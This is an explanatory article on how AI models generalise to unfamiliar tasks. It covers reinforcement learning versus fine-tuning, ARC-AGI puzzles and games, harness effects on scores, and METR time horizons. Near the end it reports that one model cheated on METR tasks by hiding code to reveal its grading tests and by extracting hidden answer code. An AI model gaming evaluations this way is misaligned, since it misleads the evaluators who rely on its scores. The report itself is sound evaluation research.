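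To test new arrangements at a fixed length, the researchers removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C or one of its four-number extensions. The original model could write such expressions but rarely used them on the right puzzles. After reinforcement learning on the remaining forms, the model learned to use the removed forms, starting with the three-number version.

Some forms stayed difficult. The table shows how often a four-number answer was correct when its last operation was a division.

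| Form of the answer | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers ÷ two numbers | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three numbers ÷ one number | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One number ÷ three numbers | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to a need to look ahead. One way to make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model writing this from left to right must write "8 ÷" before it has worked out that the bracket equals one third. Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of difficulty, so how hard these forms are depends partly on the training method.

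The paper calls this a fundamental barrier, which seems too strong. The gap between the last two rows is 16 points in the smallest model but only one and three points in the two larger ones. For subtraction, the largest model did slightly better on the form that supposedly requires more lookahead. Balanced solutions, which divide the numbers evenly, were still the easiest for all three models.

A similar pattern appears in formal mathematics, where a proof may divide into two parts. In the fine-tuning data of one theorem-proving model, 35% of such proofs had most of the work in the second part. After reinforcement learning, 29% of the model's proofs on the same problems did. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the model from before that stage was not available.

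### Joining ordinary problems together

Developers can combine existing problems into new ones. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Composition-RL* because they were running out of useful training problems. In reinforcement learning, a model learns as little from a problem it always solves as from one it never solves. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,000 mathematics problems, it was soon solving about three quarters of them on every attempt.

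The method makes the second problem depend on the answer to the first. For example, the first might ask for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The method calls this sum X, replaces a 1 in the second problem with Y, and adds the statement that Y is 6 less than X. The model is rewarded only for the final answer, but it normally has to solve both problems to get that answer right. Only 0.43% of the attempts the researchers analysed had the right final answer but a wrong value for X.

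Training on pairs greatly improved performance on chains of three problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27% | 69.39% |
| 8 billion | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14 billion | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30 billion | 58.49% | 78.38% |

If errors were independent, the smallest model's improvement would correspond to a rise in accuracy from 74% to 89% on each problem in the chain. Part of the gain probably came from practice with the unusual wording of joined problems, which the models trained on single problems did not get. But the smallest model's accuracy also improved on ordinary problems, rising from 23.3% to 30.5% on the 2024 AIME competition.

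Further tests showed that the gain depended on the model having to solve the first problem and use its answer in the second. With 12,000 training problems in each case, joined pairs raised the average score across six ordinary tests from 28.1% to 30.3%. Placing two unrelated problems in the same prompt lowered it to 24.8%, and giving the model the first answer left it almost unchanged at 28.0%.

### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

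In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), the best-known comparison of the two methods, Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model under one rule and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the training instructions used compass directions, and the test used left and right.

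Accuracy under the new navigation rule started at 80.8%, then rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning or fell to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning. In the card game, the starting score of 11.5% rose to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with supervised fine-tuning. The differences were similar when the models had to read images. But reinforcement learning still required some supervised fine-tuning first, because without it the model did not produce answers in a stable format.

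Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues challenged the general conclusion in October 2025. The fine-tuning examples had always stated the same rule, so a model could fit them without using the rule, much as the DataAlchemy models learned to ignore the second tag. When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during fine-tuning, the model followed new rules well. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning. The title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad, although their result is still a reason for caution about fine-tuning on uniform data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap partly to data, and proposes filtering fine-tuning examples to narrow it in models that process images and text.

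On new tasks, reinforcement learning often keeps some advantage over fine-tuning. A study by He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on complete worked solutions, written by a program, to problems about data structures. The model did well on problems of the sizes it was trained on, but its performance fell sharply on larger ones, where a model trained with reinforcement learning held up better.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found smaller differences on older tests, including SCAN. On SCAN commands longer than those in training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 11.9% after fine-tuning and 18.5% after further reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. On the film questions with maximum compound divergence, the average rose only from 81.1% to 83.1%. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers contained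 more of the fragments common in training, which suggests that the models were partly copying familiar patterns.

The SCAN scores are surprisingly low, given that an older model nearly solved the test with least-to-most prompting. Training a model to output the whole answer at once can evidently make worse use of its abilities than prompting it to work through the parts.

### From mathematics and code to other subjects

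Developers train heavily on mathematics and code because programs can check the answers. In July 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that improved strongly in mathematics improved little in other areas. They then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved or improved its other abilities, while supervised fine-tuning often weakened them.

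Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning show a similar difference when models are trained on code. In 2025, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta used reinforcement learning to train a Llama 3 model only on changes to real software. The model also improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse on these tasks on average.

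Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues compared reinforcement learning across six areas in June 2025 and found that its benefits carried over unevenly. Mathematics, code and science improved readily when the model trained on other areas, but logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables mostly improved only when the model trained on them directly. They suggest that the first three benefit because they are common in pretraining data. If so, mathematical training brings out knowledge and habits that the model already has, and helps less in subjects that pretraining covered thinly.

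Xu and colleagues studied the effect of adding physics to mathematical training. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects such as law, engineering and chemistry.

| Training problems | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3% | 58.6% |
| Mathematics and physics, mixed | 19.7% | 59.6% |
| Mathematics, then physics | 25.3% | 61.4% |
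| Pairs of mathematics problems | 30.5% | 61.4% |
| Physics problems joined to mathematics problems | 32.4% | 62.7% |

Adding separate physics problems slightly raised the MMLU-Pro score, but mixing the two subjects lowered the mathematics score. Joined problems gave the best scores on both tests. Most of that improvement also appeared when both problems came from mathematics, so how the problems were combined seems to have mattered more than the extra subject.

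A model can also transfer the skill of combining steps to a new domain where it hasn't practised combining them. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on string functions raised accuracy on three-step Countdown puzzles to 35%, but only for a model that had already learned the basic Countdown operations. Similarly, the travel assistant might learn to carry results forward in expense reports and then do so in bookings, but it would still need to know how to make a booking.

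### From one agent environment to another

Transfer between agent environments matters more commercially, because developers spend so much building these environments, but controlled comparisons are scarcer. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model includes one. The researchers used AI agents to generate a broad collection of environments and tasks, such as planning a trip under many constraints. They then trained a fine-tuned version of the model further, using reinforcement learning on these synthetic tasks alone.

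The model improved substantially on separate tests of customer service and general tool use. An earlier DeepSeek model, whose reinforcement learning covered only code and web search, showed no such improvement. This suggests that training in a broad collection of artificial environments can help in unfamiliar ones, and that skill with code and search does not automatically extend to other tools. The comparison did not vary the number of environments separately from their content, so it cannot show how much variety is enough.

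He and colleagues ran a small experiment on calling software functions, a basic part of an agent's work. A model trained on requests needing a single function call improved little on requests needing several, while one trained on the longer requests did well on both. Transfer is also limited when the new task requires an unfamiliar skill. When they tested models trained on one-dimensional data structures on multi-dimensional ones, or on the same problems described as stories about clinic appointments and space travel, performance improved only modestly.

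A developer who wants an agent to handle office work should be cautious about training it on isolated clicks and searches, even if it masters all of them. The agent may learn more from a smaller set of tasks that each require it to carry information from one application to another.

### New abilities or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the dispute turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

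pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If reinforcement learning raises the chance per attempt to 60%, users will see a large improvement, but pass@256 will rise only from 92% to nearly 100%.

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt, but that the original models caught up with or overtook them when both had many. They concluded that the training made models more likely to choose solutions they could already produce, and sometimes narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Fu and Liu's results fit this account. On long SCAN commands, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy from 11.0% to 18.6%, but with ten attempts the original and trained models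 both solved 23.8%.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues show how training can produce a large gain without any new method. They taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic problems written in unfamiliar symbols. Some problems gave a starting value and asked for the result, and others did the reverse. The example solutions either applied the operations in order or worked backwards. They then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems.

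| Methods in the fine-tuning examples | After fine-tuning, 2–5 steps | After reinforcement learning, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both | About 80% | At least 95% |

Each method was almost perfect on the problems it suited and right about 60% of the time on the others. The model that knew both methods initially chose between them at random, so it averaged about 80%, as each method did alone. Reinforcement learning mainly taught this model to choose the method that suited each problem. The models that knew only one method never found the other.

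Pass@k can also understate what a model has learned, because with enough attempts a model may guess a short answer after faulty reasoning. In June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues required the reasoning to be correct too, and the trained models stayed ahead of the original ones even with many attempts. An average over many problems can also hide gains, because the original model may already solve most of them given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues therefore looked separately at combinations that the original model almost never solved in many attempts, and found that reinforcement learning greatly increased the number solved.

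Tests of whether training carries over to new tasks depend on what the model learned earlier. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards, but did not help models from other families in the same way. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids uncertainty about earlier learning by pretraining a model from scratch on known chains of symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved results early, but the gains then levelled off.

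The two positions are closer than they sound, because gains in reliability multiply over a long task. Suppose a model correctly passes a result from one step to the next 10% of the time. A task with ten such connections would succeed once in ten billion attempts. If practice on pairs of steps raises the rate to 80%, the same task succeeds 11% of the time. The training has only made an existing skill more reliable, but the model can now complete a task that it could not have completed before in any realistic number of attempts. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that models often lack the ability to combine steps. Models solved more mathematics problems within a given number of attempts when the prompt listed suitable subquestions without answering them.

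There is less evidence that reinforcement learning produces a method unrelated to those a model already uses. One part of OMEGA tests this directly. In training, the model counts the words it can form from a few letters by working through the cases one at a time. In the test, it must count the words of length n it can form from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Working through cases soon becomes impractical, but the model can instead subtract the impossible words from the total. Of the 3ⁿ words, only the three that repeat a single letter n times are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. Reinforcement learning gave the Qwen models of 2025 little or no improvement on problems that required this kind of change in approach.

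## Learning an unfamiliar task while doing it

If a task is unlike anything in the training data, even after further training, the system can try to learn it while doing it. Suppose the travel assistant has to apply for a visa that a country introduced last week. Given three correctly completed forms, it may be able to fill in a fourth. This is called in-context learning. The model's parameters stay fixed, but its output depends on everything in its context, including examples of a task that wasn't in its training data. Lake and Baroni's Transformer learned invented words from a few examples in the same way.

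Examples often fit more than one rule. If all three applicants left box 12 empty, the box might be for children only, or for officials to fill in. The assistant then has to look for evidence that would distinguish these hypotheses, such as a form for a family with a child. It can write a hypothesis as a program and run it on every known example to find mismatches. On a long task, it can also keep notes, so that it still has a rule after the evidence for it has dropped out of the context. Some systems also use test-time training, briefly adjusting their own parameters on the examples the task provides.

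### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from the ARC-AGI series of tests, which began with a definition of intelligence. In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is a poor measure, because developers can buy skill with enough practice data or build it in by hand. Chollet defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system that masters a task earns

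credit = difficulty of generalising to the task ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. If two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided that they started with the same knowledge. Chollet's full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which nobody can compute in general, so the paper also offered a set of puzzles as a practical test.

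Each puzzle in that set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as keeping only the largest shape, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, built from ideas that young children have, such as objects and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires several rules or several steps at once. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, people spend an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

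Larger models and more pretraining data did little to raise ARC-AGI-1 scores, which rose when systems began to learn or reason during the test. Test-time training reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in a 2024 contest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so the format was not new to it.

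Test-time training can work even without a pretrained model. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small Transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It trains on the example pairs from all the puzzles, including those it will be tested on, but doesn't see the test answers. It also learns a separate code for each puzzle, which lets it use what it learns from one puzzle on others without confusing their rules. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

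Other systems search for a program. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the defining theme of work in 2025 as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to a single puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which several agents write and test programs for a puzzle in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. A program that fails on one of the example pairs must be wrong, so the pairs provide a partial check on any proposed solution.

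Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. In May 2025 no system listed in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) scored above 3%, and the winner of that year's contest reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the next contest, whose results came out on 4 December 2026, a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the private puzzles and three other teams passed 85%. Contest systems run offline on limited hardware, so they cannot use a leading company's model. Frieder's entry had four modest graphics processors and twelve hours to run.

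### From first action to working rules

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though most games allow only some of these. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player is not told what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

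ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains the rules of one game, cd82, in enough detail to show how a player could work them out. The player starts with only a picture and some unlabelled keys. Pressing the third key rotates a container on the screen, and pressing the fifth dips the container in paint. After trying both, the player knows what the two keys do but not their purpose in the game.

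A pattern in the top-left corner could be a target to copy. Combined with the two discoveries, this suggests that the container's orientation determines which side receives the paint, and that the player wins by turning the container to match the target and then dipping it. The player can test this hypothesis by turning the container again, dipping it and checking whether the paint lands on a different side. If it does, the player has a working model of the rules and can plan the remaining moves instead of trying keys.

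In the game cd82, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 learned what the third key did by its fourth step and saw the paint by its sixth, but it never connected either discovery to the target and scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went wrong earlier by mistaking cd82 for a game about falling sand or spreading colours. ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by the two models and found that the most common failure was noticing an effect without working out the rule behind it, as Opus did in cd82.

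Both models also kept mistaking new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. This is a typical out-of-distribution error, in which a model responds to a surface resemblance with a strategy from its training data. Success could also mislead them. Opus finished the first level of another game, ka59, in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved matching and pushing shapes, and Opus never recovered.

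GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was much better at turning observations into rules. In a version of the test that let it run code, it built a model of a maze game, tu93, in stages. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It added combat rules when it met guards, then a model of moving patrols, and used another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

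Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether agents do better writing a game's rules as a program than as text. All the agents could run code, but some had to maintain a program that imitated the game. The most demanding version also replayed the agent's past actions in that program and compared the results with the recorded screens. This check can reveal errors in the program, but it covers only what the agent has seen so far.

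With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the replay checks gave the best scores in all four comparisons, sometimes narrowly and with much more computing. Requiring a program alone did not always help, and GPT-5.5 did better with text. A stronger model or more reasoning often mattered more than how the agent recorded the rules. Rodionov ran each combination only once per game, so small differences mean little.

### Scoring actions against people

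ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs. Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions. For each level, let h be the median number of actions among the people who completed it (the higher of the two middle values when the number of people is even), and let a be the number the AI system used. Then

level score = (the smaller of h/a and 1.15)².

A system that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%, and one that takes twice the baseline scores 25%. Squaring the ratio gives blind trial and error almost no credit. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the average.

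Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first two levels, uses twice as many actions as the baseline on the third, and completes no more levels. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 40% here. The overall score is the average over all games.

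The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is well above typical human performance.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason indefinitely, or try thousands of moves in its own simulation, without losing points. The score only partly measures efficiency as Chollet defines it, because it counts experience gained during the game but not what the system learned beforehand.

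There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which are harder and mostly use different mechanics. The foundation uses 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, to test companies' models through their online services, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the other 55 for its contest.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table gives scores on the semi-private games during 2026. The last three models' standard scores come from Faisal, and all other figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's other publications.

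| Month | Model | Standard harness | Another harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, with no tools. A model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter in Astra's case, lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. The adapter keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

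Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase in two months.

With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

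Systems without access to a leading model scored lower, but still far higher than any model did at launch. The research group Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56%. Frieder's entry, built on an open-weight Qwen model, reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. The entry tried short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, without ever adjusting its parameters on the test games.

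### Why memory changed the scores

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen takes at least 4,096 characters (one per cell), so the record could hold at most 42 screens, and levels can take many more actions than that.

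OpenAI changed both settings to keep the model's reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to benefit from a better result, but the explanation is convincing, and the foundation's later tests of Astra showed a larger effect.

Losing earlier reasoning did no visible harm in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where a model needed only the latest total. In an unfamiliar game, the earlier reasoning contains the rules the model has worked out, so a model that loses it also loses most of what it has learned.

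Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support this account. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. It did better there with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness preserves.

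Memory explains only part of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol with both settings changed reached 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra, a newer model with similar features, came close to 100% on the harder hidden ones. Astra must also have been better at working out the rules.

More elaborate harnesses raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one in which the agent maintains a model of the game and a store of memories. All scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

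| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept and old material summarised | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's agent with a game model and memory | 85.1% |
| Rodionov's agent with replay checks | About 99% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning effort setting, also completed every public level in Rodionov's text-only version, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. A strong model that has persistent notes and can run code evidently needs little further structure on these games.

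In August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that another of its systems, AVO, had scored 100% on the public games using Claude Opus 5. AVO has persistent memory, tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA compares this score with a 30% baseline for the model alone, which matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games. If the baseline comes from there, some of the gain is due to the public games being easier. The 13.3% and 85.1% in the table are a cleaner comparison.

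A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet therefore distinguishes between software made for the test, which official scores exclude, and general settings that any customer can use. The two settings that OpenAI changed are general ones, which are permitted.

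### General adaptation or familiar games?

A high score could mean that a model can adapt to unfamiliar tasks, or that developers have trained it on so many similar games that little about a new one is unfamiliar. There is good evidence that something like the second explanation applies to the older puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers but did not mention ARC-AGI or the colours that the numbers stand for. The model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

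Keeping test puzzles private offers limited protection, because a developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by program and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of repetitions could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the private ones would no longer be out of distribution. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, the foundation believes this has happened with both older tests, whether or not developers intended it.

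Scores on the older puzzles are also poor predictors of scores on the games. In ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and a DeepSeek model scores 78.1% and 5.81%. If high puzzle scores reflected a general ability to learn new tasks, one would expect these models to do better on the games. But the games also require exploration and memory, and a harness that discarded reasoning could have lowered these models' scores.

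Developers could have treated the games the same way as the puzzles. The foundation released the first ones in mid-2025, they all share an interface, and a program can check whether a player has won. Companies have not disclosed enough about their training data for outsiders to know whether they did. Rodionov warns that because GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, its near-perfect scores on them show only that those games have become too easy to be informative. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) likewise calls the private games the decisive test of whether its agent's tools work on games in general.

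The hidden games are better evidence of adaptation. Their designers avoided making them resemble existing video games, and treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. In most of the games, a player cannot know at the start what the keys do or how to win. Astra recorded such details in its notes as it played. In one game, s5i5, it invented a shorthand for the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the positions of the controls that changed them. A model that had only memorised other games would be unlikely to write down the right facts about this one, and would probably need many more actions than a person.

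Both explanations are probably partly right. Models may already know the interface, common mechanics and useful habits such as testing one key at a time, and still have to learn each game's particular rules. This would be real generalisation, but less of it than a player without that preparation would need. Under Chollet's formula, a million practice games would count as experience and lower the credit for the same result. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game being played, so it cannot distinguish a player who had such practice from one who did not.

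Preparation can contribute a lot to a contest entry's performance. Frieder's system learned each test game only through its context and files, but Frieder had also trained one of the selected versions with reinforcement learning on recordings of agents at work. Such a system can adapt to a new game, but its success is weak evidence of how the same model would handle a different kind of task. In a test further from ARC's format, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training cutoff. But the game is a sequel to a popular one, so much of the strategy may have been familiar.

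The foundation does not regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence. The games are small, have fixed goals and always respond to the same action in the same way, whereas a travel assistant may have to deal with changes to hotel prices or a client's plans. A more informative test would change the interface and the type of goal as well as the rules, so that practice on similar games would help less. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and, according to Faisal, wants it to test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

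## How current systems do on unfamiliar real work

Most paid work is slower and less tidy than the ARC-AGI-3 games. It can last for days, depend on unwritten facts, and end with a person deciding whether the result is good enough. To measure how AI systems perform on such work, some researchers grade tasks by how long they take people, and others check whether a client would accept the result. Others give the systems questions that nobody had answered when their training data were collected.

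### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure comes from the evaluation group METR. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the human working time of tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Skilled people first do each task, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

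P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.7. It should succeed on 38% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), or about an hour and 40 minutes, which is a better guide for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. Unlike the horizon formula for steps, this curve does not assume a constant error rate. It only summarises results across tasks of different lengths.

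Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years, and progress then sped up. On METR's current set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

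The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks take people days, and METR had to guess the human time for many of those that do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Later models are considerably stronger than Opus 4.6, so these tasks can no longer measure the best of them precisely.

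Time-horizon estimates depend more on choices in the analysis as fewer tasks remain that are too hard for the models. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if those estimates were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours or 28.

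Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

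In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

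A long horizon is also ambiguous evidence of generalisation. One task may take a person ten hours because it has many routine steps, and another because it needs an idea that few people would have. Both count as ten-hour tasks, but the first mainly tests length, while the second may test a new combination or something more novel. METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and related fields, which developers train on heavily. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* therefore objects to the common use of the trend as a forecast for office work in general.

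### Differences between domains

In July 2025, METR used other organisations' tests to estimate time horizons in areas beyond software. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, so a model that could write a program that would take a person an hour could still fail to navigate a menu. The horizons for screen use were nevertheless growing at a similar pace to those for software and mathematics.

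The levels have since risen everywhere, but differences remain. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also calculates it for separate subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Progress has been fastest in these two subjects. Epoch AI studied whether AI progress had accelerated and found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It warned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

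For its update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models rated arguments less well than people did.

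The models are improving at these tasks too. METR placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests of AI abilities, whereas the models of a year earlier were clearly below it. This is a demanding test of novelty, because METR wants tests that do not exist yet. But the staff also judge a design by their own tastes and by which tests METR already has, and a model may not have that information.

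### Paid and professional work

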